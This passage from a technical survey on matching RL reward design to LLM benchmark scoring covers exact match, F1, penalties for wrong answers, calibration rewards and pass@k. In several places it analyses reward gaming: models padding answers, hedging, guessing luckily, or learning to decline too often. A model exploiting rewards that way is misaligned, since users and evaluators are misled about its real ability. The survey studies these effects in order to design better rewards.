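Neither partial reward catches the lucky query. Comparing parts is worse than execution match here because it ranks two wrong queries above a correct one, much as text similarity did with patches. Comparing rows ranks failures more usefully, but it also rewards returning the whole table. Running the queries on a second database catches the lucky match without rewarding any particular way of writing the query.

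A partial reward may still help a model that rarely writes a working query, for the same reason that partial credit for tests helps early in training. The experiments with code suggest combining the partial reward with execution match instead of using it alone. If a benchmark scores by execution match, checking queries on the added databases makes the reward stricter than the score, but these extra checks reject only queries whose success depends on the particular data.

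Running the queries on more databases doesn't help if the reference query is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found annotation errors in 62% of a text-to-SQL sample. Some of these errors may not change the returned rows, and the sample may not represent other datasets. But when an error does change the rows, execution match rejects the correct query and rewards the model for reproducing the mistake.

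## Question answering with partial credit and penalties for wrong answers

Benchmarks of short factual questions, such as "Who was US president in 2010?", score an answer by comparing its words with those in the answer key. A program can't test these answers by running them, as it can with a database query. Some benchmarks require an exact match, and others give partial credit. A few also subtract points for wrong answers, so a model can score higher by leaving questions blank.

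### Exact match and token F1

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines the two main rules. Under both, a program first puts the answer and the key in lower case and removes punctuation. Exact match then gives 1 if the answer is identical to any accepted key and 0 otherwise. Token F1 counts shared words. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key, recall, R, is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, and

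F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the correct answer is "Barack Hussein Obama" and the model answers "Barack Obama". The exact-match score is 0, while the F1 score is 0.8 (precision 2/2, recall 2/3), which seems fairer. But F1 also gives 0.5 to "Michelle Obama" when the correct answer is "Barack Obama".

The two rules can favor answers of different lengths. Suppose a model knows who the president was but not which form of his name the answer key uses, and that 40% of keys use only the last name, 30% use two names and 30% use all three. The table shows the average reward for each way of answering.

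| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obama | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Barack Obama | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Barack Hussein Obama | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Training on F1 would teach the model to give two names, which lowers its score on an exact-match benchmark by 10 points. The drop is smaller if the benchmark accepts several spellings.

F1 can also reward hedging. If a model assigns a 50% probability to Warsaw and 40% to Krakow, answering "Warsaw" scores 0.5 on average under both F1 and exact match. Answering "Warsaw, Krakow" gets an F1 of 2/3 if either city is right, which averages 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, but it always scores zero under exact match.

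### Search agents trained with each reward

*Search-R1* (2025) trains a model to write search queries, read the retrieved passages and answer. Its reward is an exact match on the final answer. It has no format term because the model already followed the required structure.

Later projects often chose F1. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared F1 with exact match and found that F1 led to longer outputs and better results. *ZeroSearch* (2025) switched to F1 because its model had learned to write very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Exact match should not encourage this, since it rejects any answer with extra words. The behavior would make sense if the checker accepted any answer that contained the correct one.

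Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in the Search-R1 setup (*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*). They trained two Qwen2.5 models with PPO, which is older than GRPO and uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. The table gives average scores across seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
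| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The 7B model trained on the F1 reward scored lower more because it stopped answering questions than because its answers were longer. When its score fell sharply, its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. The F1 reward did make answers about 18% longer early in training, but length can't explain most of the deficit, because the model also scored lower on F1 itself.

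Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse under F1 to a missing answer and a wrong answer both earning 0. But exact match also gives both 0, and training with it was more stable. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more, since many wrong answers earn partial credit. Subtracting 0.1 for giving no answer and 0.1 for never searching stopped the collapse. The comparison doesn't include exact match with the same penalties, so the gain over plain exact match may come from the penalties rather than from F1.

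A much smaller model did worst when trained with exact match as the reward. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on MuSiQue, whose questions each require two to four linked facts. They compared three rewards, using three random seeds, and tested the models on seven benchmarks. The untrained model had an average exact-match score of 0.092. The table gives the best results within the first 180 steps.

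| Reward | Exact match, mean of three seeds | Range across seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.249–0.301 |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.283–0.318 |
| F1, with 0.1 for wrong but well-formed answers | 0.307 | 0.292–0.322 |

The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the benchmark used the same rule. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that right answers were too rare for the model to learn much from it. At the start, under 5% of outputs matched exactly. If outputs are independent, about 79% of groups of five would contain no match, and those groups produce no update. F1 can still rank the outputs in such groups. The team didn't record how often groups tied, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

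The evidence for the ranking is also limited. If the reward made no difference, a given reward would still come last with all three seeds one time in 27 by chance. In the longest run, the exact-match reward recovered to 0.318 and overtook the F1 reward with the 0.1 floor. The team picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks it reported, which inflates all the scores.

In both studies, the reward that did worse produced a model that often failed to answer. On questions that need several facts, 22.8% of the small model's attempts ended without an answer after exact-match training, compared with 12.7% after F1 training and 5.0% with the floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was slightly more accurate than the others. A team could therefore keep exact match if its model often earns that reward, start with F1 if it rarely does, and track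 how many questions go unanswered in either case.

### When a wrong answer costs points

A penalty for failing to answer makes sense if the benchmark gives nothing for a blank. Other benchmarks make a wrong answer worse than a blank. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than 0 only if

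p > c / (1 + c).

With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so a model should always guess. With a penalty of c = 1, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong.

For example, suppose a model is 90% confident on 40 questions of a 100-question test and 20% confident on the other 60, and is right at those rates. If it answers everything, it gets 36 + 12 = 48 right and 52 wrong. If it answers only the 40 high-confidence questions, it gets 36 right and 4 wrong.

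| Penalty c | Threshold | Score, answering all 100 | Score, answering only the 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 48 | 36 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | 32 |
| 9 | 90% | −420 | 0 |

Training with the wrong penalty lowers the benchmark score, whether the penalty is too high or too low. A model trained to answer only the 40 questions loses 12 points on a right-or-wrong benchmark, and one trained to answer everything loses 36 when c = 1.

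*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. A model can't infer rare facts, such as a stranger's birthday, from patterns, so it will get many of them wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but under right-or-wrong scoring a guess might earn a point and an admission of ignorance never does. A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it doesn't know.

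The team examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a reasonable answer with invented details.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold in each prompt. A threshold of t corresponds to a penalty of t / (1 − t), so a wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (For 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every penalty, because it can change how readily it answers instead of answering equally readily at all of them.

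The argument about scores is simple arithmetic. The claim that benchmarks cause the behavior is separate, and the paper doesn't test it by training models with different rewards, but two other studies do.

### A reward with three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong one. They compared it with a binary reward that treated declining as a wrong answer. The next table shows the GRPO advantages under the three-valued reward for three groups of eight outputs.

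| Right / wrong / declined | Advantage if right | If wrong | If declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / 5 / 3 | – | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| 1 / 4 / 3 | +1.98 | −0.90 | +0.54 |
| 5 / 1 / 2 | +0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 |

Declining gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold from the formula. The second row shows that a group with at least one right answer doesn't always discourage the model from declining, although the paper describes every such group as doing so. Under the right-or-wrong reward, declining and answering wrongly always get the same advantage, and the model learns nothing from the first group.

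The team trained two models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks, with and without retrieved documents. A language model graded the answers. Each cell shows the average percentage of questions answered correctly, then the percentage answered incorrectly. The model declined to answer the rest.

| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-valued reward |
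| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.1-8B, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, without | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |

As expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument, the right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated declining to answer. It also produced the most right answers in every row. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the models trained with the three-valued reward score higher, between 5.7 and 25.6, while those trained with the right-or-wrong reward score between −42.0 and 4.5.

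### Rewarding honest confidence

A model trained with the three-valued reward has learned one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to answer every question and state its confidence, q, as a number between 0 and 1. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

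c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one gets 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the average Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on q, and it is smallest when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true chance. Its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

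The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Adding the correctness term removes that incentive, but it would not do so if a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

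Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two documents. They removed one or both of the needed documents from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. They trained separate models on mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. Each table cell gives accuracy, then this calibration error.

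| Training | HotpotQA | Six other benchmarks, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 | 56.1% / 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 | 72.9% / 0.26 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% / 0.07 | 53.9% / 0.24 | 72.9% / 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 72.7% / 0.10 |

RLCR lost less than a point of accuracy on the training tasks and greatly reduced the calibration error. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward apparently learned to claim near-certainty every time, since its calibration error of 0.37 is exactly what always stating 100% confidence would produce at 63% accuracy. That model wasn't trained to state its confidence, so the second model is a fairer comparison. RLCR was only slightly better than the second model, but it needs one model instead of two.

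The prompt also asked the RLCR model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number. This discussion explains little of the improvement. Without it, RLCR's error on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, while adding it to the other model only lowered that model's error from 0.37 to 0.34.

On a benchmark with penalties, a program could withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold. The same model could then be used with any penalty, and it would still answer every question on a right-or-wrong benchmark. How much this helps depends on whether the model gives higher confidence to its right answers, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that said 62% for every question would be perfectly calibrated on HotpotQA, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which questions to skip. Its Brier score would be 0.24, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21. RLCR gives a randomly chosen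 right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time. This is useful, but many wrong answers would still be above the threshold.

### AA-Omniscience

One current benchmark with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and a language model grades the answers. The score is

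100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions),

so the penalty is 1. A partly correct answer, such as a number rounded too far, counts the same as a blank.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, tied for the most, but its wrong answers brought its score down to about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly and had the highest score, 4.8.

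Scores have since risen a lot, but accuracy and score can still give different rankings. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but third by score, with 20 points against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. GPT-5.5 must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. By September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with 44 points. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 67%, but scored 43 because it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly.

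The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gave a wrong answer on the questions it failed to get right. In September, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with only a billion parameters, which presumably declined most questions. The rate alone would be a poor reward, because a policy could reach 0% by never answering. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that, on a newer version of the benchmark from November, an unreleased Google model had the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that got at least 45% of questions right. A model can therefore have a low rate without declining nearly every question.

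### Can a penalty make a model decline too often?

A penalty can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. Early in training, a model that is wrong more often than right can also raise its score to zero by declining every question. Once the model declines in all eight outputs to a question, it gets no signal from that question to start answering again.

In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the three-valued reward reduced the number of right answers. For Llama with documents, right answers fell by 7.8 points relative to the right-or-wrong reward, while wrong ones fell by 28.9. If the reward only turned answers into blanks, about 7.8 / 36.7 = 21% of the answers it removed were right, compared with between 12% and 22% in the other three rows. All are far below the 50% threshold, so on average declining scored better than answering under this penalty. The models may still have declined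 some questions that they would have answered correctly.

The team also varied the reward for declining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining *a*, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with documents. The last three columns, calculated from the reported percentages, give each model's score on benchmarks that award −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining.

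| Reward for declining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at −0.5 | Score at 0 | Score at +0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (right-or-wrong) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

If the benchmark counts only right answers, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scores highest. If the benchmark gives 0 or +0.5 for declining, the model trained with the same value for declining scores highest. But if it gives −0.5, the model trained with 0 scores two points higher than the one trained with −0.5, though another run might reverse so small a gap. This is some of the most direct evidence that a reward should match the scoring rule, but it comes from one model on one benchmark.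 Setting the reward for declining too high made the model too cautious, reducing right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6.

The worst case of excessive declining came from R-Tuning, a comparison method with no penalty. It samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, trains the model to imitate "I don't know". On GSM8K, the resulting model declined 91.3% of questions and got only 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right. Neither model's training questions were about mathematics. A reward that compares declining with the model's own attempts seems safer than examples that only show it when to give up. Testing the model on a few easy questions from outside the training set would reveal the problem early.

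## Benchmarks that count several attempts or limit length

Most of the scoring rules described so far apply to one output per question. Some benchmarks sample several outputs and combine the verdicts, and most stop an output after a maximum number of tokens. Both settings are part of the scoring rule, and changing either can reverse the ranking of two models, even with the same answer key and extractor.

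### Three ways to score several attempts

Suppose a model answers the bakery question eight times. The right answer is 89, and three attempts give it, while four give 84 and one gives 79. The average score over the attempts is 3/8 = 0.375. A majority vote takes the most common answer, 84, and scores 0. Pass@8 scores 1 because at least one attempt is right. If the five wrong attempts had all given different answers, the majority vote would also have scored 1.

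Averaging accuracy over 8 or 32 attempts estimates pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, with less noise. An ordinary reward for each correct output therefore matches this metric. Pass@k makes the most sense when something can identify the correct attempt afterwards, as a test suite can for code.

If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark has to estimate this from samples. Drawing exactly k attempts gives only a 0 or a 1 per question, which *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) avoids because of the high variance. The usual method draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c right ones and computes

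1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain only wrong ones. With 2 right attempts out of 16 and k = 8, it is 3,003 / 12,870 ≈ 0.233, so the estimate is 0.767. Putting p = 2/16 into the first formula gives 0.656 instead, and this shortcut is too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that the estimate based on sets is unbiased. Each set of k attempts is a fair sample, and averaging over all the sets keeps it fair.

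### Why a reward per attempt can favor the wrong policy

On a single question, raising p also raises pass@k. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the two goals call for an update in the same direction and differ only in its size. The factor between them is the slope of pass@k,

k(1 − p)^(k − 1).

For k = 8, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is about 5.6 at p = 0.05 and 0.06 at p = 0.5. A small increase in p on the harder question therefore raises pass@8 about 90 times as much as the same increase on the easier one, while it raises an average over attempts equally for both. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also gives the harder question more weight, but only by a factor of about 2.3.

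Here are two policies on a benchmark with two questions. For the majority vote, we assume that all wrong attempts agree and that a coin flip settles ties.

| Success rates on the two questions | Average | Pass@8 | Majority vote of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The first policy earns a higher reward per attempt, but its pass@8 is barely half the second's. The first also scores higher under majority voting, though the second could score higher if the wrong answers were scattered.

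This choice arises because all questions share the model's parameters, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Barakat and colleagues measured this conflict in two distilled DeepSeek models, using MATH problems that the models almost always or almost never solved. Updates that helped with the hard problems tended to lower average accuracy. In one model, the pass@k weights were so uneven that 86 hard problems outweighed 464 easy ones. They left out problems of medium difficulty and looked only at the model's final layer, so the conflict may be milder in ordinary training.

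### Turning pass@k into a reward

Walder and Karkhanis call their method PKPO. It takes n attempts at a question and considers every possible set of k of them. A set scores 1 if it contains a right attempt. Each attempt then gets credit for the difference it makes, which is the set's score minus the score the set would have without it, added up over all the sets it belongs to and divided by C(n, k). A wrong attempt never makes a difference and gets 0. A right one makes a difference only if the other k − 1 attempts in the set are all wrong, so its credit is

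C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k).

In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), each set of k attempts gets one reward, the highest among its members. The method normalizes these rewards across sets, as GRPO does across outputs, and passes each set's advantage on to its members. The team first split the attempts into separate sets, then drew sets at random, and finally derived a formula for the average over all possible sets. With w wrong attempts out of n, let R = 1 − C(w, k) / C(n, k) be the share of sets that succeed, and let S = √(R(1 − R)). The advantages are

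right: (1 − R) / S

wrong: (1 − R − C(w − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)) / S.

The next table compares both methods with ordinary GRPO for eight attempts and k = 4.

| Right attempts | GRPO: right / wrong | PKPO credit: right / wrong | Pass@k Training: right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.50 / 0 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | 0.29 / 0 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.06 / 0 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
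| 5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 0.01 / 0 | no signal |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 | no signal |

Both methods nearly ignore a question once half the attempts succeed. Neither gets anything from a question on which every attempt fails.

PKPO's credits would have almost no effect in standard GRPO. All correct attempts in a group share one credit and all wrong ones get 0, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would restore the ordinary GRPO advantages in every row but the last. Pass@k Training avoids this because it normalizes across sets of attempts rather than single attempts.

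### What it gains and what it costs

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 attempts per question, setting k to 1 (the ordinary reward per attempt), 2, 4 or 8. The figures are percentages averaged over three seeds.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained for k = 1 | Pass@1, trained for k = 8 | Pass@8, trained for k = 1 | Pass@8, trained for k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
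| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 65.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 71.1 | 76.8 |

Training for k = 8 raised pass@8 by 3.6 to 10.5 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points. In all 16 comparisons across models, tasks and values of k, the highest pass@k came from the run trained for that k. This is some of the clearest evidence that matching the reward to the scoring rule improves the benchmark score.

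The smaller differences may be noise, though. Each further attempt should add less to pass@k than the one before, but for Llama's code run with k = 1, the second attempt added 0.07 points and the next two together added 1.77. This suggests noise of around a point in the figures.

Barakat and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After 500 steps of training for pass@8 on MATH problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%, which makes the model worse for anyone who will use a single answer.

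Walder and Karkhanis avoided this loss by training for k = 8 during the first 1,500 steps and for k = 1 afterwards. The final model beat the ordinary one at every k above 1 and matched it at pass@1. On easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning that was very hard for these models, training for k = 8 raised Gemma2-9B's pass@1 to 26.7%, compared with 2.0% with the ordinary reward. The model had found a solution to 84% of the training puzzles with the k = 8 reward, but only 12% with the ordinary reward.

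Chen, Qin and colleagues tested Pass@k Training on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 |
| Reward per attempt | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 |
| Pass@k Training | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Pass@k Training, then reward per attempt | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

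The smaller model, which rarely solved a puzzle, improved on both measures. The larger model's pass@1 fell by 0.7 points while its pass@k rose by 1.4 points. Much of the 7B model's gain in the last row came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. Some of the 7B model's gain may be due simply to the additional training in the second stage.

The team also checked whether the benefit came from the positive advantages that some wrong attempts receive when they are in the same set as a right one. Rewarding 10% to 50% of wrong attempts at random made the results worse, so the benefit depends on which attempts get credit.

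These results suggest that when right answers are rare, training for pass@k early on is worth trying whether the benchmark counts one attempt or several, but that when right answers are already common, it helps only if the benchmark counts several.

### Does training shrink what a model can solve?

Some models trained with a separate reward for each attempt improve at pass@1 but fall behind their own base models when both get many attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2026) trace this observation to the paper that introduced GRPO. Yue and colleagues then studied it systematically in 2025 and concluded that the base model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR makes it find them more often but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

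Chaudhry's experiment with generated counting problems fits the first half of this. After GRPO training, a single sampled output was correct far more often, but with 64 attempts the base model solved 98.0% of problems and the trained models 95.7% to 96.7%. The difference could be due to chance, since the test had 100 problems, and the base model's score left almost no room for improvement.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found a clearer decline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems, and tested it on two harder benchmarks. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

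They attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 for that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further updates can hardly raise it, but they make the policy less varied.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that the overall decline doesn't prove that the model learned nothing new. Some problems that the base model failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more went the other way. Some of the new solutions may just be luck, because a problem with a 0.2% success rate goes unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time. In a more convincing experiment, updating only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Standard GRPO would get no training signal from such groups, so the update presumably made failed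 outputs less likely without comparing them with the group.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, locates the damage in problems the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight sampled answers contains no correct one 92% of the time, so these problems contribute almost nothing to training. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the shared parameters, and the model can lose its rare correct solutions before training reinforces them.

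Zhou's remedy excludes such problems from GRPO and instead penalizes the policy for moving away from the base model on them. Zhou reports better pass@1 and better coverage at large k than ordinary GRPO over three seeds. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did nearly the opposite, training only on the problems that Zhou would exclude. Both could work, since Zhou's method preserves rare solutions and theirs searches for new ones, but nobody has compared them directly.

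### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues question the base model's figures instead. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses in that range would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999^1024 ≈ 64%. A model that guesses better than random would succeed more often. At large k, pass@k can therefore credit a model for problems it doesn't know how to solve.

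They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer, are correct. The formula is the same, except that c counts only these attempts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times, and the team inspected some cases by hand.

On ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B quickly caught up with a version trained with DAPO as k increased, and sometimes overtook it. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could solve most problems properly, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. For code, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests, another RLVR model beat its starting model on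 ordinary pass@k for most versions of LiveCodeBench.

The argument about guessing is strong, but the new measure has a similar weakness. A problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts just one flawed solution in 1,024 attempts. The judge could also wrongly reject correct solutions, which could lower the base model's score if its reasoning is harder for the judge to follow. Wen and colleagues name the reliance on a language model as the judge as a key limitation.

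Training on answers alone doesn't remove bad reasoning either. In a repeat of the DAPO training, the model answered most training questions correctly nearly every time after 400 steps, but the judge still found reasoning errors in around 30% of the correct responses to a typical question. When all the responses sampled for a question are correct, they get the same reward, so further training on that question can't fix the errors.

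The dispute matters a great deal to anyone who uses pass@256 to measure what a model can work out. It matters less to a team that only wants a high pass@256 on AIME, because the benchmark counts lucky guesses and a policy that guesses more widely scores higher.

### When an output hits the limit

A benchmark normally gives zero to an output that reaches the token limit before it states an answer. Training code can do the same, or it can mask the output (leave it out of the update). DAPO subtracts a penalty that is zero up to a soft limit and then rises linearly to 1 at the hard limit.

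Suppose two of eight outputs are right, four finish with a wrong answer, and two reach the length limit. The six that finish are all shorter than the soft limit. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Masking an output also removes it from the group's mean and standard deviation. The advantages are as follows.

| Treatment of cut-off outputs | Right | Wrong but finished | Cut off |
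| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scored as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Masked | +1.41 | −0.71 | no update |
| Gradual penalty | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

Scoring an unfinished output as wrong matches the benchmark exactly, but it may penalize the policy for sound reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that the DAPO paper treats such penalties as noise in the reward. But a policy can learn to avoid these penalties by writing less, so they are closer to a systematic error than a random one.

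Masking avoids penalizing good solutions that are cut off, but it also removes any incentive to finish within the limit. According to a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, masking helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. One likely reason is that a short limit cuts off many sound solutions, while outputs that reach a long limit have more often gone wrong.

The gradual penalty lowers the reward before an output reaches the limit, but this makes it differ from the benchmark's rule between the two limits. A right answer halfway through that range earns 0.5 in training and 1 on the benchmark. If all eight outputs are right and fall in this range, differing only in length, GRPO's normalization turns those differences into a full-sized update towards shorter text. In the table, the penalty also removes all pressure against finished wrong answers.

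In Chaudhry's runs with the plain version, outputs that reached 4,352 tokens scored zero in training and in testing, yet GRPO often increased the number of outputs that hit this limit. The harder problems had more steps and larger ranges of numbers than any in training. The last column gives the accuracy among outputs that finished, calculated from the other figures.

| Training | Cut off, ordinary problems | Cut off, harder problems | Accuracy, harder problems | Accuracy if finished |
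| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 13.0% | 25.0% | 29% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, mixed problems | 2.0% | 12.2% | 27.3% | 31% |
| GRPO, easy problems | 3.0% | 26.2% | 33.8% | 46% |
| GRPO, mixed problems | 8.7% | 47.5% | 30.8% | 59% |

The model trained with GRPO on mixed problems hit the length limit before finishing almost half its answers on the harder set. It scored below the model trained on easy problems, though its accuracy was much higher, at 59%, on the answers it finished. Those were probably answers to easier problems, so 59% overstates its ability. Still, with a higher limit it might well outscore the other model.

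### Different limits in training and testing

The harder problems act much like a mismatch between length limits, because a solution length that suits the training problems no longer suits the test. A direct mismatch works like the earlier example with boxed answers. Suppose a policy can write 2,000-token solutions that are right 50% of the time or 6,000-token solutions that are right 65% of the time.

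| Habit | Score with a limit of 4,000 | Score with a limit of 8,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short solutions | 50% | 50% |
| Long solutions | 0% | 65% |

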